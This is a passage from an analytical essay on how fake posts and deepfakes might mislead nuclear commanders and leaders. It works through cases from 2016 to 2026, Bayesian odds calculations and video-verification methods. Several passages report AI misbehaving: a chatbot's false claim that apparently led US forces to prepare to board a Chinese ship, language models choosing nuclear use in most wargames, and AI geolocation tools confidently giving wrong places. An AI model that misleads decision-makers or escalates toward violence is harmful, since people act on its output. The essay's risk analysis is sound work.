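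On 14 May, about a day and a half after the midnight posts, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said it had no information of any leak or release from a Pakistani nuclear facility (Suryavanshi 2025, *Did India Strike Pakistan's Alleged Nuclear Site Kirana Hills?*). India's foreign ministry had already said that the country's military action was "entirely within the conventional domain", Firstpost reported. An air force, a foreign ministry and an international agency all made statements in response to the rumour, but nobody has reported any change in either country's forces because of it.

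Most of these posts came after the ceasefire, so this was a weaker test than it may appear. If the same memo had appeared on 9 May, while missiles were still being fired, people might have thought that India was trying to destroy Pakistan's nuclear weapons, which would have been a reason to use or move them. Pakistan's officers could have checked the site, but the United States and China would have found that harder, and Indian officers might have worried about how Pakistan would respond to a leak it blamed on India.

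Seismic data do not always stop such rumours. After a magnitude 4.5 earthquake in Iran on 5 October 2024, users of X claimed that Iran had tested a nuclear weapon, and many cited seismic data as proof. Fernando (2025), in *The propagation of seismic waves, misinformation and disinformation*, attributes the claim to misreading of the data. The story reached news media in several countries within hours. SciTechDaily reported that researchers had traced one of the most widely shared posts to an account tied to Russian-supported disinformation campaigns. A trained seismologist can usually tell an earthquake from an explosion, but a journalist or politician may interpret the same trace to fit their expectations.

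### What the governments were reacting to

Real events are enough to explain that week's diplomacy. US Vice President JD Vance called Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, on 9 May to express concern about escalation. According to a New York Times report cited by the Arms Control Association, top American officials became particularly worried after the strike on Nur Khan, which is near the headquarters of Pakistan's military and of the division that oversees its nuclear forces. In *Stability Under Pressure*, Akhtar (2026) credits the ceasefire mainly to American diplomacy, along with contact between the two armies' directors of military operations, and argues that nuclear deterrence did not collapse.

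Others put more weight on the false reports. Matt Korda of SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, said that strikes on nuclear-related military sites together with third-party disinformation "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis". A later SIPRI paper warned that the conflict could have "easily spiralled", according to The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pak N-clash* (2026). These are informed judgements about what might have happened, but neither Korda nor the paper identifies a decision that a false report changed. Korda is right to worry about the combination, since the Kirana Hills rumour was believable only because India had bombed a nearby air base.

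### A launch report from an army

On 18 May, eight days after the ceasefire, the Indian Army's official account posted a video that it said showed Pakistan using a Shaheen, a ballistic missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. The army deleted the video after NDTV and other Indian media picked it up, according to Arab News' *Pakistan denies Indian reports of nuclear-capable missile deployment*. The next day, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected the claim in its *Statement by the Spokesperson in response to Indian Media's baseless claims* (2025) and said that Pakistan had used shorter-range Fatah missiles. The ministry also said that the army had deleted the video on realising that it was unsubstantiated, but had offered no explanation.

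The Indian army's false report came closer to a mistaken warning than any other in this conflict, because a nuclear state's armed forces said that Pakistan had launched a missile built to carry nuclear weapons. The army's public-relations staff were presumably responsible, and nothing suggests that India's radar operators believed the report or that India's forces reacted. The mistake was only an embarrassment because the fighting had stopped and everyone knew that no nuclear weapon had exploded. If the report had appeared during the fighting, Pakistani officers might have wondered whether India was preparing an excuse to escalate.

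### Iran in 2025 and 2026

*AI-Driven Information Warfare* (Fattahi, 2025) reports that during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, AI-generated videos of invented missile strikes on Tel Aviv spread in five languages within hours. After American bombers attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 21 June, DW's *Fact check* (2025) found that popular videos said to show the attack were fake or old. Because real missiles were hitting Israel and real bombs were falling on Iran, an officer refuting one of these videos would have had to show that the particular strike it claimed to depict had not happened.

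Fattahi also describes an operation, which he attributes to Israel, that released deepfakes within an hour of real strikes. Such fakes are even harder to expose because sensors would detect a real explosion, and only the details of the video would be false.

Two AI-generated reports falsely claimed that Pakistan had threatened to use nuclear weapons against Israel if Iran came under attack. According to Khan's *Did Pakistan threaten nuclear action against Israel?*, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, called a viral video of the supposed threat fabricated. Asif, who had believed the 2016 fake, also denied the threat. Dawn's *Disinfo on nuclear backing for Iran swiftly dispelled* credits the ministers' speed with averting a regional escalation. However, there is no public sign that Israel believed the threat, so there may have been little risk of escalation.

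Within hours of the start of the war on Iran on 28 February 2026, a video falsely purported to show the aftermath of an Iranian missile attack on Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey where the United States reportedly keeps nuclear bombs. In Daily Sabah's *Anatomy of a phone call from Tel Aviv*, a Turkish columnist recalls that a reporter in Israel rang to ask whether the attack was real. A real attack would have struck a NATO member. The video was plausible because Iran was firing missiles at other targets that day. With so many real launches to follow, officers would have had to check the missiles' tracks or call the base to rule out a hit.

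There seems to be no public count of how many people saw the video. The column also describes a WhatsApp message that passed off a photograph of Russian space rockets as a nuclear missile factory and claimed that Israel had a similar weapon aimed at Ankara. One of the few view counts from this war is for an AI-generated clip of President Trump warning Pakistan to stay out, which had 751,000 views on Instagram when Geo Fact Check's *Fact-check* (2026) examined it. Neither Turkey nor NATO is known to have changed its readiness because of the Incirlik video. The only publicly known case from this war in which false information prompted American forces to move is that of the Chinese ship, which began with a chatbot's mistake.

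### An Oreshnik that never flew

In February 2025 Forbes reported that Russia had fired an Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at Kyiv on the 6th, and that it had malfunctioned and exploded on Russian soil. The report relied on Kirill Sazonov, a Ukrainian war correspondent. Two Ukrainian government centres that counter disinformation denied it, one of them the next day, and Forbes then said that its report was false, according to The Week's *Did Russia's Oreshnik missile just fail and explode in Russian soil?*

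Air-raid sirens in Kyiv that morning gave people on the ground some evidence for the story. They could find none against it, since a failed launch would explain why nothing landed. The United States could have checked the story with infrared satellites, but there is no public record of a statement from Washington.

Andrii Kovalenko, who heads one of the Ukrainian centres, argued that Russia must warn Western countries before such launches and had not done so. The lack of a warning is fair evidence against a test or demonstration shot, but poor evidence against a surprise attack, which a state would not announce. No government is known to have changed its alert level over the claim, which described a missile that had already failed.

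### Hacked alerts in Russia and Ukraine

On 1 November 2026 hackers broke into the national alert apps of both Ukraine and Russia. *Residents Horrified as Hackers Seize Control of Emergency Alert System* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Ukraine's Air Alert app sent false warnings of radioactive and chemical hazards that evening. One message in Russian opened with "Hi!", announced a nationwide nuclear alert and said an Oreshnik missile was on its way. Soon afterwards the Russian emergency ministry's app warned users that nuclear warheads were heading for "every region" of Russia and told them to seek shelter and stock three weeks' food. The hackers also posted false alarms on official regional emergency channels.

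Ukrainian officials shut the app down, and the air force spoke of "hostile interference". Russian officials said the situation was under control and asked people not to spread rumours. Nobody has publicly identified the hackers. They attacked both countries, so they may not have been working for either, though a government could also have hacked its own side's app to avoid suspicion.

This false alert differed from Hawaii's mainly because somebody sent it on purpose, during a war, in a country with one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Russia's own warning officers could check the claim against their sensors, but foreign officers watching Russia may have found the message harder to interpret. A government about to launch a nuclear attack might well tell its people to take shelter first, so foreign officers could mistake an official-looking order to do so for strategic warning of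 an attack. The chatty wording of the Ukrainian message would have raised doubts, but a more careful hacker could copy the style of a genuine alert.

There is no public evidence that Russia, Ukraine or any NATO country changed its forces' readiness that night. The known harm was that Ukrainians went without an app that warns them of real missiles until officials restored it.

### When a government makes the claim

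Russia's October 2022 allegations were different because the government made them openly. Sergei Shoigu, then the defence minister, called his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts and told them that Ukraine might be preparing to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. The American, British and French governments jointly rejected the claim within a day. At Ukraine's request, IAEA inspectors then visited three sites and found no sign of such work.

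*Introduction* (Drollette, 2026) summarises the Ukrainian scholar Polina Sinovets's argument that Vladimir Putin spread the story, with the help of deepfakes, to justify in advance a possible Russian use of a tactical nuclear weapon. She argues that he wanted to frighten Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew from Kherson across the Dnipro river. This is an inference from the timing and from Russia's interests, since nobody outside the Kremlin knows what Putin intended.

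No other false report described here had a clearer effect on governments. Three governments responded jointly and an international agency sent inspectors, because they could not ignore a claim made by a defence minister. They knew who was speaking and that the message was genuine, but they had to work out why Russia was making the claim. A false allegation from a nuclear state can itself be evidence that the state is preparing to do something, so Western governments had reason to watch Russia's forces more closely afterwards, even though they were sure the claim was untrue.

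### Did official channels resist, or would nobody know?

These cases could be read as evidence that nuclear-armed governments are hard to fool. Millions of people saw false strike reports in May 2025, and India and Pakistan still stopped fighting within four days. When governments responded to such reports, they usually denied them. They also had better ways to check the reports than fact-checkers have, including soldiers at the reported site and a line of communication to the other army.

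This reading fits governments' military actions better than their public statements, since an Indian minister, the Indian Army and a Pakistani government account all put out false material themselves. It also rests on fairly easy tests, because most of the strike reports were boasts and the worst nuclear rumours came after the ceasefire. No believable false report of an enemy launch is known to have coincided with an ambiguous satellite or radar signal, the combination that would matter most.

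Alternatively, there may have been a near miss that nobody outside government has heard about. The Chinese ship case stayed secret for months. The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani organisation, studied the May 2025 crisis across several platforms for *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It could not see what people shared in private channels, and often could not tell who was behind an account. Researchers know far less about what officers saw at work. Neither India nor Pakistan seems to have published an account of what its nuclear command believed that week.

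A rough calculation shows how little the lack of public evidence proves about a brief internal scare. Suppose that the chance of one somewhere in these conflicts was 20% to begin with, and that such a scare would have become public by now one time in ten. Having found no report of one, the chance is still:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18

or 18%. A large change in alert is harder to hide, because other countries can see bombers take off and launchers leave their bases. If such a change would have become public four times in five, the same starting figure falls much further:

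(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05

The starting figure and the chances of disclosure are guesses. Still, the public record is fairly good evidence that false reports did not cause a major nuclear alert in these years. It is very weak evidence about whether an officer in Rawalpindi, Delhi or Moscow believed a false report for ten minutes.

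## How far could false posts push officers or a leader towards believing in an attack?

How much a false post matters depends on what its reader already knows. Participants in the October 2018 workshop worked from the hypothesis that posts matter only when they tip an assessment that is already doubtful. They adopted this hypothesis to simplify the problem, according to Technology for Global Security.

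Nuclear commanders used to depend almost entirely on classified channels, which may have shielded them from rumours, but presidents now announce policy on social media. Officers in a crisis also often have conflicting sensor data and ambiguous intelligence, so a false post may not seem especially unreliable by comparison, particularly if it agrees with what a commander already thinks.

### Weighing a post against an alarm

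Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that an attack is happening divided by the chance that it is not. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the attack is real than if it is not. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

To turn odds into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

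All the figures in the following example are invented. Suppose that the odds of an attack at some moment are 1 to 10,000. A satellite then raises an alarm of a kind that is 1,000 times more probable in a real attack than otherwise:

1/10,000 × 1,000 = 0.1, and 0.1 / 1.1 ≈ 9%

The alarm is strong evidence, but attacks are so rare that it is still probably false.

Next, videos appear online showing missiles rising from the place where the satellite detected heat. If people would post such videos within minutes in 90% of real attacks but in only 4.5% of false alarms, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.045, or 20. The officer's odds that the attack is real should then rise from 0.1 to 2, a probability of 67%.

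Now suppose that fakes are common enough for such videos to appear in half of all false alarms. Hoaxers would not know about the alarm, so this is plausible only in a crisis in which people are constantly posting fake launches. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, and the probability of an attack rises only from 9% to 15%. The videos may look exactly the same as they did when fakes were rare, but they are weaker evidence because they now often appear when nothing has happened. An officer who formed their habits when fakes were rare might still use a likelihood ratio of 20, and would then be 67% sure of an attack when they should be 15% sure.

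Counting copies as separate evidence is a worse mistake. Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If ten accounts post the same clip, the ratio is still 1.8. If the officer or their briefing software treats the ten posts as independent, the ratio becomes 1.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 357, and the probability rises to 97%.

| What follows the satellite alarm | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack |
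|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 9% |
| Videos, when fakes are rare | 20 | 67% |
| Videos, when fakes are common | 1.8 | 15% |
| Ten copies of one video, wrongly counted as ten witnesses | 357 | 97% |
| No videos, when fakes are rare | 0.1 | 1% |
| No videos, when fakes are common | 0.2 | 2% |

Nobody outside government knows the true figures, and warning officers presumably don't do this calculation during an alarm. The American warning teams have also not published percentages for "medium" and "high" confidence. The example also assumes that whatever triggered the warning satellite did not produce the videos too. A rocket carrying a commercial satellite could do both, since it gives off heat and people film it. The videos would then show only that something took off, which the officer already knew, and would hardly be evidence of an attack.

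### When does a post make a difference?

The arithmetic supports the workshop's hypothesis up to a point. Without a satellite alarm, videos with a likelihood ratio of 20 raise the probability of attack from 0.01% to only 0.2%. If an officer is already 99% sure of an attack, the same videos add almost nothing to that certainty. They have the most effect on someone who starts at about 18%, raising that person's estimate to about 82%.

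Routine alarms are much more clearly false than the one in the example. The United States had 1,152 moderately serious false alarms from 1977 to 1984 and no attacks. When something has happened in none of *n* trials, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its probability at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, which here is 3/1,152, or about 0.26%. Even if an officer started from that limit, the twenty-to-one videos would raise the officer's estimated probability of an attack to only 5%. The 9% in the example therefore describes an unusually worrying alarm, or an ordinary one in a very tense week.

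The hypothesis is less secure if people count badly. Suppose an officer with no satellite alarm sees four copies of a video and treats them as four independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 20:

1/10,000 × 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 16, and 16 / 17 ≈ 94%

In this case, posts alone have created the alarm. A state with good satellites can check it, because the absence of a heat signal is evidence against an attack. If its satellites would miss only one real attack in a hundred, seeing no heat signal lowers the odds of an attack from 16 to 1 to about 0.16 to 1, a probability of 14%. A state without satellites can't make this check, so posts could have much more than a marginal effect there.

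Radar can provide a similar correction later. Suppose radars would show missiles in 99% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms. If they show nothing when the missiles should have come into view, the officer who was 67% sure of an attack should drop to 2%. The officer who counted ten copies as ten witnesses would drop from 97% to about 27%, which is still high for an attack that isn't happening. A false post is therefore most likely to mislead in the minutes between the satellite alarm and the first radar evidence, which is when the president's briefing begins on Blair's timeline.

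Posts from before the alarm count just as much as later ones, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. Suppose a false report that a rival's launchers have left their bases has been circulating for two days, and officers treat it as five times more probable if an attack is coming than if one is not. The odds of an attack before any alarm are then 1 to 2,000 instead of 1 to 10,000. The same satellite alarm raises the probability of an attack to 33% instead of 9%, and a video with the weak ratio of 1.8 raises it to 47%. By then the officers may no longer think of the launcher report as separate evidence, because it has become part of their general impression that the situation is bad.

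### Silence as evidence

If people would probably post videos of a real launch, a lack of videos is a reason to doubt that one happened. In the example, 10% of real attacks produce no videos in the first minutes, compared with half of false alarms when fakes are common. The likelihood ratio for a lack of videos is then 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2, which lowers the probability of attack from 9% to 2%. When fakes are rare, a lack of videos is stronger evidence and lowers the probability to 1%. Common fakes therefore make videos less useful for confirming a real attack, and also make it harder to recognize a false alarm by the lack of videos.

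The workshop's Taiwan scenario shows how hard a lack of posts can be to interpret. Satellite data indicates two missiles, one apparently heading for Okinawa and the other for Guam, which both have American bases, but nobody in China has posted about them. Radar readings are still minutes away. By the time the CIA tells the president that it can't explain the lack of posts, he has already ignored his defence secretary and asked an aide to help him choose nuclear strike options against China and North Korea.

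The CIA is right to be unsure. Suppose censors delete launch videos within minutes four times out of five, whether the videos are real or fake. Silence would then follow 82% of real attacks and 90% of false alarms, a ratio of 0.91, so it would lower the probability of an attack only from 9% to 8%. Under such censorship, silence would provide almost none of the reassurance it would in an open country.

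An analyst could learn more from missing launch reports by checking whether other posts have disappeared too. In the scenario, posts attacking Taiwan continue to flood Chinese networks, so censors are probably not blocking everything. They could be deleting launch reports selectively, or there may have been no launch. To tell which, the CIA would need to know how quickly Chinese censors usually remove footage of missile tests, which it could study in peacetime.

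In the scenario, Chinese officials tell Xi Jinping that amateur radio operators have reported American stealth bombers taking off and heading west. They also read him the American president's latest tweets, including a verse from Leviticus about proclaiming liberty, and admit that they have no idea what it means. Xi answers with a line from a classic Chinese novel, and his generals leave to issue orders on the assumption that he wants Taiwan occupied. The generals are in a hurry and guess at the meaning of an ambiguous remark, so no false post is involved in that last step. An authentic post can have the same effect.

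In the group's proposed way out of this crisis, China first turns off the nationalist campaign on its social media, confident that the Americans will notice at once and understand that it wants to back down. The Americans would probably notice, but a sudden silence across Chinese networks could also look like an attempt to hide a launch, so China would need to explain it. The group proposed that trusted intermediaries pass on the message that the missiles are conventional and will land in the sea.

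### A leader with a phone

Officers have procedures for judging evidence, and they have to persuade other officers. A national leader may have neither constraint. Dumbacher points out in Foreign Affairs that US law does not require a president to consult anyone before ordering a nuclear strike, whether in retaliation or as a first strike. The officers who receive the order check that it comes from the president, but not whether a video misled him.

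Dumbacher worries that a president could see a deepfake on his own phone. Donald Trump can see deepfakes on his phone, and he and many of his close advisers sometimes repost them. Dumbacher argues that if false information deceived a president for even a few minutes, it could be disastrous, because nobody can recall a missile after launch. She also thinks policymakers may trust what they see on their own devices over an intelligence assessment.

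The workshop's list of possible failures includes a political leader who relies on social media and overrules a warning system that is working properly. In its NATO-Russia scenario, unverified posts from Russia and eastern Europe say that nuclear missiles are heading for American cities. The warning system also shows incoming missiles, though its information is conflicting, and Vladimir Putin is not answering the hotline. The president, a keen Twitter user, reaches for his phone. Meanwhile, people around the world are posting contradictory demands that their leaders avoid war and protect them from attack. Posts could make it politically damaging to do nothing, even if the leader believed none of them.

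A false post seems more likely to do harm if it reaches a leader before official advice does than if it contradicts advice the leader has already heard. A president who has spent five minutes believing missiles are in the air will hear the STRATCOM commander's briefing differently from one who has heard nothing, particularly if the commander reports medium confidence. P. W. Singer, an American writer on military technology, notes in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas raised in a crisis. Many of the most dangerous options in the Cuban missile crisis came from its first days, and President Kennedy's advisers had time to talk themselves out of them.

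A post is much harder to believe when it contradicts the advice a president receives. If the commander reports that no sensor has detected a launch, the president would have to believe both that the satellites had failed and that a stranger's video was genuine. A president who deeply distrusts the country's intelligence agencies could believe this, but such a president might be dangerous even without false posts.

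Dumbacher's own examples avoid this difficulty because each involves a real event. A president who had watched a deepfake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or Chinese live-fire exercises for an attack on an American ally. Sensors would confirm that missiles had flown or guns had fired, so the fake would only have to supply a hostile explanation. Officers could still object that the missile was heading for a test range, or telephone the ally to check. Even so, a false explanation of a real event is more believable than a fake launch that no satellite has seen.

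Some evidence suggests that leaders believe false material, or at least spread it. Singer writes that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including those of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and promoted them online. Pakistan's defence minister also responded to an invented nuclear threat in 2016. But politicians can share a fake without believing it, because it is useful or funny, and nobody has shown that one of these fakes affected a decision about nuclear forces. Dumbacher's two best-known examples are a 2022 deepfake of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons and a 2023 deepfake that convinced some people that Putin had declared full mobilisation. Ukraine kept fighting, and no government is known to have treated the supposed mobilisation as a sign of attack.

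The danger extends beyond Washington. According to Singer, China's Chairman Responsibility System allows only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, to order the use of nuclear weapons. It is even harder for outsiders to find out what China's leader sees before his advisers reach him.

### Judgement under pressure

Other research examines why capable people might misjudge a false report. In the book *Three Tweets to Midnight* (2020), edited by Harold Trinkunas, Herbert Lin and Benjamin Loehrke, psychologists, political scientists and social media researchers consider how the online world might affect a nuclear crisis. A chapter by Lin and the psychologist Paul Slovic describes how human intuition is poorly suited to decisions about nuclear weapons. People rely on fast, emotional reactions when they are short of time, and social media supplies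 material that provokes them.

Slovic is known for his work on psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less about each death as the number of deaths grows. This affects what a leader does about an attack more than whether he believes in one. If two presidents both think an attack is 60% likely, the one who cannot grasp what a hundred million deaths would mean may be readier to retaliate. A false post could influence either the belief or the response. For example, a fake video of a burning American city might do little to convince a president that an attack is real, but make him much angrier.

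Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could amplify human blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis. Information overload is the most relevant of these risks to false posts. A leader with seven minutes to deliberate and forty contradictory reports can read only a few, and is likely to choose those that stand out or fit what he already thinks. The reports can therefore influence him even if none is convincing by itself. But too much information can also make people hesitate, which is much safer than launching on a false alarm.

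Lin goes further in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (March 2026), where he sets out three invented scenarios. An extract in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI enabled corruption of the information environment might lead to an increased risk of nuclear escalation* (2026) contains his boldest claim, that fakes influence the first judgements about an event, the briefings that leaders receive and the stories that politicians tell, "often with more impact than traditional intelligence". He thinks fakes can do this because their makers can tailor them to the weaknesses of particular people and institutions in nuclear command and warning.

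There is little evidence for the claim that a false post could outweigh an intelligence report. An invented scenario can show how this might happen but not that it happens often, and the false reports of 2016 to 2026 include no known case of it in a nuclear command. To tailor posts to the habits of a warning centre, an attacker would also need to know what its officers read and which reports they trust, which is hard to find out. A president's tastes are far easier to study, because he displays them in public every day.

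### What experiments come close?

An ideal experiment would put experienced officers through a simulated alarm, show false posts to half of them, and compare the two groups' estimates of the chance of attack. The closest published work tests something slightly different.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear states in simulated crises. The models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, according to AI Frontiers. Payne also included accidents, in which a model's move came out more aggressive than the one it had chosen. Only that model was told about the accident, so its opponent had to guess the intention behind the move.

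An accident in these games resembles a real launch that the other side misunderstands, whereas a false post reports an event that never took place. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, also objects that the accidents could make a move more aggressive but never less, and that they occurred only after a game had reached the nuclear level of escalation. The objection is fair, because if chance can push in only one direction, more escalation is partly a result of the design. The players were also language models, and their readiness to use nuclear weapons in a game is weak evidence of what a president would do.

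In *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a simulation by Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, people wearing virtual-reality headsets play a US president who learns that missiles appear to be on their way and has only minutes to choose a response. The simulation reproduces the time pressure and uncertainty of such a decision, but it does not test the effect of false posts, since the players have no social-media feed. Adding one would be fairly simple. Half the players could see a fake launch video on a phone before the briefing, and the researchers could record how confident each player was as well as what they ordered.

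### What the sceptics say

Many people who know nuclear command well think this danger is small, partly because warning officers spend their careers dealing with signals that turn out to be nothing. In 1979 and 1980, officers twice identified alarming data as false within minutes by checking the sensors. An officer who knows that most alarms are false starts with a low estimate of the chance that a new one is real and, as the arithmetic shows, a low starting estimate is good protection against being misled by a video.

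This is convincing for the crews, but the person they advise doesn't have their training. Presidents take part in far fewer exercises, if any, and haven't spent years learning to distrust an alarm. There is also no public record of whether crews practise with fake posts, and an officer can be very good at recognising sunlight on a cloud but have no special skill at spotting deepfakes.

Sceptics can also point out that sensor data travel to the warning centres on classified networks, which a post cannot enter. An officer on a conference call hears from people with access to those data and does not need the internet to learn whether a satellite has detected a plume. This separation makes it very unlikely that a post would be mistaken for a sensor reading. It gives less protection against a post affecting how people interpret a reading, because the same people carry phones, watch television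 and read intelligence reports that may draw on public material. Shanahan, the retired lieutenant general, warns that adding AI throughout nuclear command may give leaders false confidence in the information that shapes their view of events, though he is referring to official information, which they have good reason to trust.

The option to wait is probably the best protection. Under current policy, Dumbacher notes, an American president may delay deciding until after a nuclear weapon has struck the United States, and the submarines could still retaliate. If the attack is imaginary, waiting does almost no harm, because half an hour passes without an explosion. Even a president who was 97% sure of an attack would be accepting a 3% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake if he launched at once.

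For a country with submarines at sea, that argument is very hard to rebut. Dumbacher concludes that accuracy should come before speed. But a president is not obliged to wait, and the warning system and the land-based missiles are organised so that he can choose not to. A frightened leader may also doubt that he or his communications will survive the first explosions. Waiting is less attractive for states such as Pakistan or North Korea, which have fewer weapons that could survive a first strike and may have to decide with worse information.

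Singer writes that gliding hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could leave leaders with fewer than ten minutes, compared with 15 to 30 for older missiles. This would make careful checking harder, but it would also leave less time for a false post to spread and reach a leader after an alarm. The posts that mattered would then mostly be those that had shaped opinion in the days before the alarm.

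### Do humans or machines decide the risk?

The sceptical argument that has received the most public attention is that humans, not AI, will decide whether there is a nuclear war. Singer, who makes this argument at length, warns that an enemy might manipulate whatever data a machine took in. The United States and China have both said that humans must keep control. Singer also argues that politicians who would not let a computer choose a Supreme Court judge will not let one decide whether to launch, and that authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power.

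He adds that armed forces have little need for AI for this purpose. They want it to find targets that move and hide, and to strike them quickly and repeatedly. Nuclear weapons are mainly for large targets that planners chose long ago. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, also rejects the idea that machines will make launch decisions. It predicts that AI will matter mostly by helping people think differently about escalation, risk and bargaining. This could help if it led officials to consider explanations they would otherwise have missed, such as a false report.

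Keeping humans in charge is a good answer to the fear of an AI that launches missiles, but not to the fear of false posts, which work by deceiving those humans. Singer accepts this and names misperception as one of three ways AI is already making war more likely. He cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time. Such distrust gives little protection against a deepfake, since the viewer doesn't know that AI made it.

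Human and machine errors combined in spring 2026, when US commanders prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because of a chatbot's false claim, although no one had handed a decision to a machine. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complains that the technology industry is preoccupied with AI turning against humanity and ignores this kind of failure, in which a language model misled the military under direct human supervision. He is right about the kind of failure, but he overstates the danger when he writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. Leaders could have stopped at any of the many steps between boarding a cargo ship and nuclear war.

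## Can a fake launch video or launcher sighting be exposed in minutes?

A false post can be most misleading in the minutes between a satellite alarm and the first radar evidence, so checks must be fast as well as accurate. Journalists and volunteer investigators have exposed many false war videos, and some have published how long the work took, which allows a rough estimate for a hypothetical case. Suppose somebody posts a 20-second clip of a mobile launcher raising its missile on a forest road and firing, and claims to have filmed it ten minutes ago near a named Russian town.

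Infrared satellites would show within minutes whether a missile had taken off, so a fake launch video matters most to governments without such satellites and to officers who already have an ambiguous alarm.

### Has the video appeared before?

Fact-checkers usually begin with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online. Full Fact's *From London to Java* (2025) says the British charity runs one on every picture it checks and on still frames from every video. The oldest copy often reveals where the footage came from. The search probably takes a minute or two and can settle the matter. If the forest clip turns up in a 2021 report on a missile exercise, it can't show a launch today. Several false videos from May 2025, such as those of the Beirut explosion and the Philadelphia plane crash, were old footage, which this check is designed to catch.

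Failing to find an earlier copy is only weak evidence that a video is genuine, because a new AI-made clip has none and a hoaxer can crop or mirror an old video until the search no longer finds it.

Investigators also try to reach whoever shot the footage. This can be decisive, but only if that person cooperates. In 2017 a Cairo man posted a video of a missile launcher he had found in a rubbish heap near the airport, but he wouldn't talk when a group of investigators telephoned him.

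### Where was the camera?

The time needed to locate a video varies widely. In January 2020 an Iranian missile brought down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard, and a video of the strike appeared on Telegram a day and a half later. According to CJR's *How the New York Times verified the Iran missile-strike footage* (2020), the newspaper's reporters found the corner where the camera had stood "within minutes" by matching a small cabin, rows of identical buildings and the shadow of a lamp post with satellite images. But they had already mapped the flight path, the debris and possible launch sites before the video appeared.

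Van Ess's *Tracking a Mysterious Missile Launcher Inside an Information War* recounts that it took about 20 minutes to locate the Cairo launcher. Christiaan Triebert of the investigative group Bellingcat compared the buildings in the video with satellite images of the area around the airport. He found the spot after somebody on Twitter suggested the city's ring road, and he admitted he was lucky.

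Footage from open country can take far longer to locate. In July 2014, the day before a Buk anti-aircraft missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, Ukrainian military television showed Buk launchers in a field. First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17* describes how Bellingcat took 19 months, working on and off, to find the field. Ukraine's defence ministry had named the wrong area. The searchers also mistook a radio tower in the background for a television tower, and compared the scene with a list of more than 150 television towers.

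The forest clip is more like the Buk footage than the Cairo video, because crews hide mobile launchers in places with few landmarks. If AI generated the scene, no real place will match it, but after an hour of searching, an investigator can't tell whether the forest is fake or they just haven't found it yet.

AI can speed up the search, but people still have to check the result, according to Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins (quoted in Willison, 2025). Bellingcat tested 24 AI models on its staff's holiday photographs in August 2025. Google's AI Mode did best, but GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that even the best models sometimes confidently named the wrong place. GPT-5 put a Dutch beach in France. CJR's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* reports that another tool, Perplexity Pro, got the place, date and photographer right for only one news photograph in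 ten. Newer models are probably better, but in a crisis a quick wrong answer could do more harm than no answer.

### When was it filmed?

Once investigators know the place, they can use shadows to test the claimed time. The BBC does this with SunCalc, a program that gives the sun's position for any place and time, according to GoTranscript's *BBC Explains How It Verifies Viral News Videos (Full Transcript)*. Russia's Topol-M missile is 22.7 metres long in its launch container, by the figures in Altmann (2005), in *Acoustic-Seismic Detection of Ballistic-Missile Launches for Cooperative Early Warning of Nuclear Attack*. If the raised container casts a shadow 39 metres long on level ground, the sun's height above the horizon is:

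arctan(22.7 / 39) ≈ 30°

If the sun stood at 15° near the named town ten minutes before the post, the claim is false. A match is much weaker evidence than a mismatch, because the sun returns to almost the same position at the same time on the same date every year. Footage from an exercise at the same place exactly a year earlier would pass the check. The method also fails at night, under cloud, and when nobody has identified where the footage was filmed.

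Weather helps expose fakes in some countries more than others. Deep snow in a clip supposedly filmed in July would expose the fake in seconds. The Cairo investigators learned nothing from the weather because it is nearly always sunny there. They also studied the cars, a policeman's phone case and the officers' yellow jackets, which offered hints but no proof.

The Cairo investigation took 24 hours. Dated satellite images finally settled it by showing that a building in the video did not exist in 2011 and was still unfinished in August 2016, so the video was at most about six months old. This refuted the Egyptian media's claim that the video dated from 2011, but the images could not have distinguished a video filmed that morning from one filmed a month before.

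### Other witnesses and other instruments

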